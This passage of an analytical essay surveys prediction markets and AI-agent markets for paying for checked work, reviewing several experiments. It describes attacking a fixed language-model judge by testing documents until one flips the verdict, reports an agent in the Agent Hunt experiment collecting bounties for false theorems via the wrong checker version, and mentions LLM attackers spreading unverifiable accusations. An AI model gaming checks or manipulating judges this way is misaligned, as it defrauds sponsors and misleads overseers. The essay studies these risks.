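Even the highest figure is below the $750 bond that the losing side forfeits, so the bond could pay for the vote. The 99% excludes 24 contracts that needed more stake than all UMA voters had combined, and on which an attacker could have gained more than it needed to risk.

The rewards are low partly because the protocol often needs only one or a few large voters. The protocol therefore doesn't reduce the concentration of votes that traders complain about, and it relies on the threat of forfeiture to keep those voters honest. The calculation also ignores the cost of locking up the stake. At 5% a year, locking up $120,000 for two days costs about $33, nearly three times the $12 reward in the example. Voters who would have left their tokens staked anyway lose less.

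The proof assumes that someone appeals every manipulated result and that the second authority always decides correctly. Such an appeal would have helped in the mineral-deal case, where public evidence showed that there was no agreement. It would have done little for the Strategy contract, whose wording allowed two correct answers. Liu and colleagues explicitly exclude such contracts because a protocol can't fairly punish voters for choosing either answer.

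### A language model as the judge

A language model owns no tokens and places no bets. The a16z article, by the political economist Andrew Hall, proposes writing the judge into the contract. Whoever creates the contract names an exact version of a model, the prompt it will receive and the sources it may read, and records all of this on the blockchain before trading starts. Hall accepts that the model will make mistakes but argues that it only has to be predictable, because traders can allow for its habits in the price. (a16z crypto belongs to an investment firm with money in blockchain companies.)

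That is enough for traders but not for a sponsor. If everyone knows the judge will wrongly reject a working patch, the YES claim will trade near zero. The traders will have priced it correctly, and a worker will have no reason to write the patch.

In Kota's experiment on 1,189 Kalshi questions, a vote of three models was right 83.4% of the time. Three equally accurate models with unrelated errors would have reached about 91%. The models' average confidence was a useful guide to accuracy only when all three agreed.

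| | High average confidence | Low average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| All three models agree | 97.9% right (563 questions) | 75.4% right (415) |
| Two against one | 56.5% right (46) | 58.2% right (165) |

A market could let the models settle the 563 questions in the top left, with about 12 errors, and send the other 626 to people. This would save a lot of routine work, but the contracts that traders dispute probably resemble the bottom row, where the models did little better than a coin toss.

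Kota sorts the errors into five kinds, including these four. In the simplest, the search misses the decisive document. Asked whether the actor Glen Powell had hosted an episode of *Saturday Night Live*, the models received ten articles that didn't mention him and wrongly answered no. In the second, the models misread the timing of the evidence. Asked whether a stock index had reached a certain level, they had only old forecasts and took the absence of newer figures as a sign that it never had. In the third, a model makes something up. One decided that a question about the word "Star" in the lyrics of a Taylor Swift album was about a performer called Star. In the fourth, the models share a habit of interpretation, such as demanding explicit confirmation that a bill had become law when the rest of the evidence strongly suggested it had.

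The fifth is persuasion, in which a confident but wrong model talks a correct one out of its answer. Kota blames this for the drop of seven percentage points, to 76%, when the models debated, but the study's own counts don't support that explanation. In total, the models changed only 88 answers after reading one another's arguments, 45 from right to wrong and 43 from wrong to right. A net loss of two answers can't account for the drop. The models must have been doing worse before the debate began. When all three agreed in the first round, they were right 80% of the time, compared with 88% in the version without debate. Something else about the two runs must have differed, so the experiment is weak evidence about whether debate helps.

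Nobody was trying to fool these models, either. In a real market, an agent could privately run the same model with the same prompt and test documents until it found one that changed the verdict. It would then only have to get that document into one of the permitted sources. Attackers can practise this way because the judge is fixed in advance, which also lets traders inspect it. Hall recommends relying on many independent sources, which makes the attack harder.

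### Settling on submitted evidence

The evidence markets of Hossain and colleagues also depend on a language model. These markets pay traders for the test questions that decide which of two models is better at a task. Once the market has collected *K* questions, each model's score θ is the share of them it answered correctly. A lottery then picks the winner, and each model's chance is proportional to e^(θ/τ), where the sponsor chooses τ.

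The lottery limits what traders can gain by holding back questions that hurt their side. Hossain and colleagues prove that if a trader has *m* questions, withholding any of them changes the lottery's probabilities for the possible results by at most *m*/(τ*K*) in total.

| τ | Better model's chance of winning | Most the trader can shift that chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 73% | 25 percentage points |
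| 1 | 52.5% | 2.5 percentage points |

The truthfulness theorem builds on this limit. If an outside event settles the market, a trader does best by submitting all its evidence and stating its true belief. If the evidence itself settles the market, then for any small amount ε the sponsor can choose τ so that no trader gains more than ε by holding evidence back. This guarantee requires a lottery close to a coin toss. The sponsor can ignore the lottery and read the scores directly, but the traders still bet on the lottery.

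The theorem covers withholding information but not making it up, so someone has to reject questions that are irrelevant, duplicated or wrong. Other traders are poorly suited to this because they gain from rejecting evidence against their own bets. Hossain and colleagues use a language model instead. Traders who disagree with a decision bid for the right to challenge it, and the highest bidder puts up a stake and writes a counter-argument. The same model then decides again based on the whole exchange. If it reverses its decision, the challenger gets the stake back and a small reward. Otherwise, the challenger loses the stake.

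This makes frivolous challenges expensive. It doesn't help much against mistakes the model can't recognise. An agent that knows which arguments sway the model can also win undeserved challenges. Hossain and colleagues concede the model remains a single point of failure, but expect such errors to become rarer as models improve.

### Breaking a dispute into smaller ones

A dispute over a mathematical proof can end without a vote or a judge. *Smart Proofs via Smart Contracts* (Carré, Gabriel and colleagues, 2021) describes a protocol called SPRIG that starts with a short proof and adds detail only where somebody doubts it.

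A claimer publishes a sketch, a list of statements that together are supposed to imply the theorem, and posts a stake. A skeptic who doubts one of the statements posts a bounty and asks for details. The claimer, or anyone else, can answer with a sketch for that statement, which the skeptic can question in turn. A good answer earns the bounty. If no answer survives, the skeptic gets its bounty back along with the claimer's stake, and the proof fails. Response times and sketch lengths are limited. After a fixed number of levels, say nine, the claimer has to supply a complete formal proof of the statement still disputed, and a proof checker decides.

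If every statement broke down into ten smaller ones, nine levels would produce a billion steps, but a single line of questioning would pass through only nine of them. It will often end sooner, because a claimer who knows that a step is false has no reason to keep paying to defend it.

The stake and the bounty determine which questions are worth asking. Suppose the stake is $100, the bounty is $20, and the skeptic thinks there is a gap with probability *a*. Asking pays if 100*a* > 20(1 − *a*), or when *a* is above one in six. Skeptics therefore don't question obvious steps, and readers of the finished debate can see which steps were in doubt. The under-checking problem remains, because if claimers are nearly always right, nobody asks anything and a rare false proof goes through.

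The sketches leave out most of the argument, but every statement in them has to be in a formal language from the start. Otherwise the two sides could disagree about what a statement means, and the proof checker couldn't settle the disagreement. Carré and colleagues also assumed that complete formal proofs were usually too long to write. AI has weakened that assumption, as the 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem shows. A claimer could now submit the whole proof, though people would learn less from it than from a sketch and a few pointed questions.

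### Could this work for ordinary tasks?

A dispute about a long computation can be settled by narrowing it to a single step. Suppose two agents run the same program for a million steps and get different results. They compare their records at the halfway point. If the records match there, the disagreement is in the second half; otherwise, it is in the first. They then divide that half in the same way, and after about twenty comparisons they reach a single step on which they differ, which a computer can quickly rerun. A dispute about whether a patch passed 500 tests is even simpler, because the challenger can name one test it thinks failed, and anyone can rerun it.

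"This peace agreement is permanent" is harder to settle. A claimer might divide it into smaller statements: both governments have signed, the text has no end date, and neither side can withdraw at will. Anyone can check these by reading the text, but a skeptic can accept all three and still deny that they add up to a permanent peace. SPRIG allows a formal check of whether the smaller statements imply the larger one. Here the claimer and the skeptic disagree about that implication, so dividing the claim doesn't settle their dispute.

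The smallest statements also need a judge, because a proof checker can't interpret a treaty. A language model may be far more reliable on "does the text contain an end date?" than on "is this permanent?", but a dishonest skeptic can choose which statement to dispute. If a true claim rests on 100 small statements and the model judges each correctly 99% of the time, with independent errors, there is a 63% chance that it gets at least one wrong. A skeptic that runs the model in advance can find an error and dispute that statement.

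Some of this work is better done before anyone trades. A sponsor can write the smaller statements into the contract and define the outcome by them, so nobody has to argue later about what "permanent" means. The definition may not match what everyone has in mind, but traders can read it before they bet. The Strategy contract needed only one more clause, stating whether a sale counts on the day it happens or the day somebody confirms it.

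## What happened when AI agents were put into markets?

In the patch market, agents buy fully collateralized claims on a piece of work, some of them do the work, and a program determines who gets the money. Researchers have tested parts of this arrangement by offering coding agents bounties for proofs, having language models trade claims about a calculation, letting agents hire one another, and giving models real money to bet with. None of these experiments combines binary claims with work that the agents do themselves and a program checks. Most also lack a comparison that would show whether the market helped.

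### Bounties for a textbook

In *Agent Hunt*, Brown, Kaliszyk and Urban (2026) had four coding agents formalize about 200 pages of a topology textbook, which means rewriting its definitions and proofs in a language that a proof checker, here Megalodon, can read. Two agents ran on OpenAI's Codex 5.3, one on Claude Opus 4.6 and one on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Opus had first spent about eight hours writing 230 definitions and 393 theorems without proofs. It also priced the estimated effort for each proof at $100 an hour, and these estimates became bounties worth 45,000 imaginary dollars in total. The agents could not change the definitions or theorems afterwards, so they could not make a bounty easier to collect. A proof counted if Megalodon accepted it.

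This is a market in bounties, but one of its rules works much like a binary claim. An agent could pay 10% of a bounty to lock a theorem for up to 24 hours. If anyone proved the theorem in that time, the agent with the lock received the whole bounty. On a $100 bounty, the agent paid $10 and got $100 if a proof arrived, just as if it had bought 100 YES claims at 10 cents each. But the agents didn't trade locks with one another, and a lock always cost 10% of the bounty, so its price didn't reflect how likely the theorem was to be proved.

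In 63 hours, the four agents expanded the file from 19,000 to 121,000 lines, or about 39,000 lines a day. A single agent working on the first part of the same book had averaged about 7,000. Most of the difference comes from having four agents, each only about one and a half times as fast as the single one. The comparison is rough because the material differed and longer proofs aren't necessarily better. The four agents fully proved 21 theorems with proofs of more than 400 lines each, at a cost of about $150 in subscriptions, but they were far from finishing the book.

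Each agent came to work mostly on its own part of the subject, though nobody assigned roles. Brown and colleagues trace one result in detail, the theorem that the "fundamental group" of a space really is a group. It carried a bounty of 100 tokens (the imaginary dollars), and seven results it depended on carried another 1,045. An agent called Alice collected 950 tokens and another, Bob, collected 195. Bob also proved 11 smaller results that Alice used, and nobody paid for those. So agents will sometimes prove a lemma that has no bounty, perhaps because they need it themselves or because, as here, they have been told they will get bonuses if the whole group finishes early.

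The agents could also post bounties of their own, but they rarely paid one another this way. Of the 709 tokens in these bounties, 114 went to a different agent, 279 went back to the agent that had offered them, and 312 were still unclaimed at the end.

Several things went wrong:

- The textbook gives no proofs for its exercises, so Opus badly underestimated them. The agent called Charlie wrote 800 lines for a 10-token bounty, while Alice received 165 tokens for a proof of about the same length.
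- Bob had nearly finished a proof of 3,716 lines but couldn't lock the theorem, because it already held the maximum of ten locks. Alice replaced the proof with a complete one and collected the bounty. If Bob had held YES claims on the theorem, Alice's proof would have paid Bob too.
- Charlie ran the wrong version of Megalodon, submitted false theorems and collected bounties for them. Brown and colleagues discovered this in one of their regular manual checks and reset Charlie's balance.
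- The definition of sine and cosine was faulty. It requires two continuous functions with the right values at zero and the usual addition formulas, but the constants 0 and 1 satisfy it too. This probably helped to block a central theorem about the circle, on which the agents' proof of Brouwer's fixed-point theorem depends.

The last failure is a drawback of setting the statements in advance. An agent working alone on the earlier part of the book could correct a bad definition when it found one. In the market, the agents would have had to notice the mistake, write a second definition and build on that instead.

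Brown and colleagues did not run the same agents without bounties, but leave that comparison to future work. It matters because agents could spend tokens only on locks and new bounties. Having more tokens didn't get an agent more computing time or a place in the next experiment, so the bounties could influence the agents only through their instructions. One simple test would be to shuffle the bounty amounts among the theorems. If the agents still chose the same theorems, the amounts would have had no effect.

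Constantine and colleagues give profit more weight. Their communities of proving agents evolve according to their market gains and losses, and the preliminary findings are about whether this makes the communities more profitable. But a community could become more profitable without proving more theorems, for example by learning which bounties pay too much for the work involved, so theorems proved per dollar of computing would be a better measure.

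*Agora* (Ahuja, 2025) is a market built around a shared library of Lean proofs. Participants hold assets whose value depends on how the library develops, so someone who contributes a useful definition or lemma could profit even if nobody offered a bounty for it. These assets are not binary claims, and the money is imaginary. When Ahuja announced the market, only people had taken part, so there were no results from AI agents. Ahuja planned to add language models and eventually train them in the market, using profit as a rough measure of their skill. Jason Rute, a Lean user, replied that he could probably write code to exploit the system in a day using known weaknesses. Ahuja conceded that its security was "very flimsy" and planned to add stricter proof checks before any training.

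### Buying and selling claims inside a calculation

*MoCA-Agent* (Abdallah, Elmadany and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses a market to answer individual questions about tables, mostly financial ones. A language model first splits the question into at most ten claims, for example that a certain cell contains the revenue for 2019 or that the answer should be a percentage. Four copies of the model, acting as an extractor, a formula specialist, an accountant and a skeptic, then buy or sell each claim. The system discards the claims that do badly in this trading, and the model uses the rest to write a short program that calculates the answer. The model is Qwen3.6-27B, an open model of moderate size.

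Nobody puts up money on these claims or gets paid according to whether they are true, so they are binary claims in name only. A claim's price is the share of its orders that are buys, with each order weighted by its size, its stated price and a small factor for the trader's role. The system accepts a claim at 0.62 or above and rejects it at 0.38 or below.

Under this rule, a lower asking price can raise the market price. Suppose the extractor bids 90 cents for five units of a claim and the skeptic offers to sell five. If the skeptic asks 90 cents, the rule sets the price at 0.51 and the claim remains uncertain. If the skeptic asks only 10 cents, which would express much stronger doubt in an ordinary market, the rule sets the price at 0.90 and the system accepts the claim. The rule makes sense only if the "price" of a sell order represents the trader's confidence that the claim is false, in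 which case the procedure is a weighted vote.

Abdallah and colleagues removed one component at a time to see what each contributed. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on two question sets, FinQA and MultiHiertt.

| Version | FinQA | MultiHiertt | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 78.3 | 71.2 | 74.7 |
| One trader instead of four | 73.4 | 68.5 | 70.9 |
| No second program written without the market | 72.0 | 67.2 | 69.6 |
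| No repair of faulty programs | 74.5 | 69.0 | 71.8 |
| No arbiter when the two programs conflict | 75.5 | 68.3 | 71.9 |

Replacing four traders with one lowers the score by 3.8 points, but this removes three opinions along with the trading. A yes-or-no vote on each claim by the same four roles would have separated the two effects. The most valuable component was the second program, which a single agent writes without using the market.

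The full system also beat three other multi-agent systems running on the same model. On MultiHiertt it led the best of them by 7.5 points, and a version with one trader led by 4.8, so most of the lead doesn't depend on having four traders. But on FinQA the one-trader version fell slightly behind. The full system makes six to ten model calls per question and costs about five times as much as writing one program directly.

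*From Competition to Coordination* (Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues, 2025) uses only two participants, both running on the same model. A "market maker" answers a question with a probability and its reasons. A "trader" then writes an argument intended to move the probability as far as possible, and the market maker answers again. The exchange stops after ten answers, or earlier if the last three probabilities are within 0.2 of one another. This is a loose test of agreement, since probabilities of 0.45, 0.55 and 0.60 pass it even though the answer has changed from no to yes.

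The trader buys no claim and can't lose anything. In an ordinary market, a trader who pushes the price away from the truth expects to lose money. Here the trader succeeds whenever the number moves, in either direction, so only the market maker's judgement favours true arguments.

Gho and colleagues tested 16 models on five sets of questions about facts, common sense and ethics, and compared each model's last answer with its first. The Qwen models improved by an average of 6 to 10 percentage points, depending on the question set. The GPT models' average change ranged from a loss of 1 point to a gain of 2.7, and the Llama models' from a loss of 0.9 to a gain of 5. Accuracy fell in 22 of the 80 combinations of model and question set.

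The first answer takes one model call, while the last can take 19. Some models may have improved only because they could reconsider, and the experiment has no condition in which a model reconsiders ten times without a trader. Gho and colleagues also compared their method with debate between models, which takes several calls too, and report accuracy up to 8% higher. That comparison is better evidence that the format matters, although debate produced larger gains over its own starting point in some configurations. Neither this experiment nor MoCA-Agent included financial incentives, so neither can show that such incentives improve answers.

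### Bidding for the next turn

*Economy of Minds* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes a language-model version of the systems mentioned earlier, in which small programs bid for the right to act next. All agents use the same model with different instructions, and only those that judge themselves relevant to the next step can bid. As before, the winner pays the previous winner and keeps any reward. The first agent's payment leaves the system.

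Suppose a planner, a solver and a verifier bid $2, $5 and $7 on a problem with a $10 reward.

| Agent | Pays | Profit if the answer is right | Profit if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | $2 | +$3 | +$3 |
| Solver | $5 | +$2 | +$2 |
| Verifier | $7 | +$3 | −$7 |

The planner profits even if the answer is wrong, much as the first agent in the patch market did after selling its claim on Wednesday. Bad plans hurt it only later, when verifiers that overpay have gone bankrupt and their successors no longer act on its work. The agents trade the right to continue a task, and their payment depends on the next bid, so these are not binary claims. They also don't need full collateral, because an agent's balance can fall below zero.

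When that happens, the system removes the agent and creates a modified replacement. It also copies the richest agents with small changes and charges every agent rent, so an agent that never acts eventually disappears. A new agent bids slightly more than its strongest competitor, which guarantees it one trial. The balances are simulated, and either a benchmark's answers or a simulator determines the rewards.

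Qi and colleagues tried this on five kinds of task. On mathematics problems, agents built on the small model Llama 3.1 8B could each write only about 128 tokens (roughly a hundred words) at a time. The group solved 15.9% of the problems before training and 57.0% at its best afterwards. The same model working alone without the limit solved 51.9%, but the group's mean score, 43.9%, was lower than the single model's. On a hardware design task, the group's designs scored 39.3 on a combined measure of energy and delay, where lower is better, while a single agent with the same model scored 43.1.

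The ablations on financial research questions give some idea of where the gains come from.

| Version | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Full system | 52.5% |
| Without the auction | 48.0% |
| Without copying rich agents | 33.5% |
| Without replacing bankrupt agents | 26.0% |
| One agent with all the tools | 45.0% |

Removing the auction lowered performance by 4.5 points, while removing either form of selection lowered it by about 20 or more. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from rewriting instructions and keeping the versions that work. The payments may still help, because they determine which agents become rich. An experiment that selected agents by the whole group's reward, without payments between them, could measure that effect.

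More attempts alone don't seem to explain the results. On a task of reducing the cost of sending data between cloud providers, the group cut it from about 1,035 to an average of 673, while the best of many attempts by several agents reached only 999. Qi and colleagues train the group with the market, then switch off all payments, rewards and replacements for the final tests.

### Hiring one another

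*Diagon* (Liu, Shang and Jin, 2026) studied a labour market of 25 agents, five on each of five inexpensive models, including GPT 5.4 Nano and Claude Haiku 4.5. The 234 tasks ranged from editing documents to querying data. Each agent posted tasks, and others submitted sealed bids with a price and a plan. The agent that posted a task, the buyer, chose a contractor and inspected the finished work. It had to pay half the contractor's bid and could decide how much of the other half to pay. The money was simulated, but the agents' costs reflected the computing they used.

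These are ordinary contracts settled by the buyer. A benchmark also scored the work, but the buyer didn't see the score before paying, so the experiment shows how well AI buyers judge what they receive. They recognised excellent work and obvious failures. For work that scored above zero but below half marks, the correlation between quality and payment was only 0.16. Even when the work scored at least half marks, buyers paid noticeably less than the agreed price 14% of the time.

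An automatic checker would remove this discretion. Liu, Shang and Jin did not measure how much that would help, because they did not try a version in which the benchmark score set the payment.

The market created 1.58 times as much value per completed task, after computing costs, as agents that did all their own tasks. The agents had different skills, though, so some of this gain probably came from sending tasks to agents that were good at them. A program that matched tasks to skills might have achieved the same without bids or payments. The figure also leaves out tasks that nobody finished.

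When the rules let agents see which model their partners ran on, they mostly stopped trading with other models, and the quality of the work did not improve. When the market replaced unprofitable agents six times as fast, both quality and wealth fell, which is a warning to operators who plan to select agents by profit. A contract for a single task didn't earn enough to pay for the thinking that went into bidding, choosing and evaluating, so each contract covered ten tasks. A market in claims on small patches would have similar costs.

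*Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) studied cheating more directly. Ng and Shen told 18 copies of DeepSeek-V3 to care only about their own gain. Each agent could produce one of three goods but benefited only from consuming the other two, so it had to barter. Either side of a trade could take the other's goods and deliver nothing. Over 200 rounds, they added up to 16 agents that always cheated, and compared eight sets of rules by the average gain of the honest agents.

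| Rules | Total gain per honest agent |
|---|---|
| A neutral program can carry out the exchange | 1,556 |
| Agents can drop trading partners and find new ones | 1,352 |
| An automatic regulator fines and suspends cheats | 1,288 |
| Messages only | 1,209 |
| Contracts with a fixed penalty for breach | 1,130 |
| Public reputation scores | 1,105 |
| Complaints to a court, for a fee | 852 |
| Agents can pay to punish others | 685 |

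The agents traded goods rather than claims, but the best rule works much like escrow. If both sides hand their trade to the program, it either delivers both halves or cancels the exchange, so neither can cheat. Under contracts with penalties, the closest equivalent to a bond, agents completed only 2,717 trades, compared with 12,563 when they could only send messages. They refused many contracts or let them expire, and they broke 21% of those that came due.

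Ng and Shen attribute the neutral program's success partly to its ease of use and the volume of trade it supported. But it had 8,330 trades, fewer than with messages alone, so the quality of the trades must have mattered more than their number.

They then used language models to attack the best rule and improved the attackers' instructions five times. The strongest version cited real trades and added accusations about motives that nobody could check. It reduced the honest agents' gain by 13%, to 1,350, but the first version had raised it by 14%, to 1,773. Each condition ran only once, so differences of this size may be due to chance, and the order of the middle rows in the table could easily change in a second run.

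### Forecasts and real money

Public prediction markets offer real binary claims with full collateral, but the agents can only forecast the outcomes. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov summarise Prediction Arena, an experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which six leading models traded on their own with real money for 57 days. On Kalshi, every model lost between 16% and 30.8% of its capital. On Polymarket, the average loss was 1.1%. The exchanges settled the claims as usual.

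A gap that large between two exchanges is another sign that trading profit is a poor measure of forecasting skill. Profit also depends on fees, timing, the choice of contracts and the size of bets. Gu, Kagan and colleagues (2026), in *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?*, point out that the classical equivalence between accuracy and profit holds only for a specific kind of automated market maker, which Kalshi and Polymarket don't use. An agent that correctly values a claim at 51 cents earns nothing if the best offer is also 51 cents, even if the midpoint between the best bid and that offer is 50 cents. The experiment ended before late April 2026, so newer models may do better.

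Agha (2026) designed a system that could help explain such losses. It evolves a population of about 500 Polymarket trading agents that all use the same 72-billion-parameter model. Each agent trades when its estimate differs from the price, and the analysis relates the profit on a trade to the size of that difference. If large differences mostly reflect the agents' own mistakes, an agent that bets more when it disagrees more with the price will lose money faster.

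Nechepurenko and Shuvalov's own system, Foresight Arena, involves no trading. An agent's score is the Brier penalty of the Polymarket price at the deadline minus the Brier penalty of the agent's forecast. If the price is 60 cents, the agent forecasts 80%, and the event happens, the agent scores 0.16 − 0.04, or +0.12. If the event doesn't happen, it scores 0.36 − 0.64, or −0.28. An agent that copies the price always scores zero. Agents risk no capital, and Polymarket's settlement decides the outcome.

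The published leaderboard comes from a simulation that uses the names of real models as placeholders, so it is not evidence about those models. The three simulated agents designed to have more information than the market beat it by only 0.003 to 0.005 on average over 350 questions, which is too little to distinguish from luck.

### The missing test

The table compares the designs.

| What the agents traded | What they could lose | What decided the result | Comparison | Binary claims? |
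|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bounties for textbook proofs | Imaginary money | Proof checker | One agent on another part of the book | No, though locks come close |
| Assets tied to a proof library | Imaginary money | Growth of the library | None | No |
| Claims about a calculation | Nothing | Nothing settled the claims | Same system with parts removed, other systems | In name only |
| Arguments about a probability | Nothing | The market maker's judgement | The model's first answer, debate | No |
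| The right to act next | Simulated wealth and survival | Benchmark or simulator | Single agents, same system with parts removed | No |
| Contracts for tasks | Simulated wealth and survival | The buyer | Agents doing their own tasks | No |
| Goods | Simulated gains | The agents or the rules of the simulation | Messages only | No |
| Claims on public events | Real money | The exchange | Six models on two exchanges | Yes |
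| Nothing (scored forecasts) | Nothing | Polymarket's settlement | The market price | No |

The proof bounties pay for checked work but involve no tradable claims, while the real-money experiment uses claims on events the agents can't influence. To test whether claims are a good way to pay for work, researchers would have to give the same agents the same tasks, checker and budget, and change only the payment method. One group would trade binary claims on whether each patch passes. A second would compete for plain bounties. In a third, a simple program would assign the patches, and the operator would reward each agent directly for every patch that passes.

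The budget would have to include the computing spent on trading. Otherwise the group with claims might do better just because it made more model calls. Profit would also have to influence the agents in the same way in all three groups, whether through instructions, selection or training. The researchers could then count the patches that pass hidden tests, the attempts to cheat and the cost of each working patch. In the first group, they could also check whether the prices predicted success better than a single model's forecast.

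If bounties produce a working patch 60% of the time and claims 70%, the test would need about 350 patches in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If claims raise the rate only to 65%, it would need nearly 1,500. A fourth group could trade claims that pay out at random. If that group repaired as many patches as the first, the financial incentive would have added nothing beyond the extra discussion.
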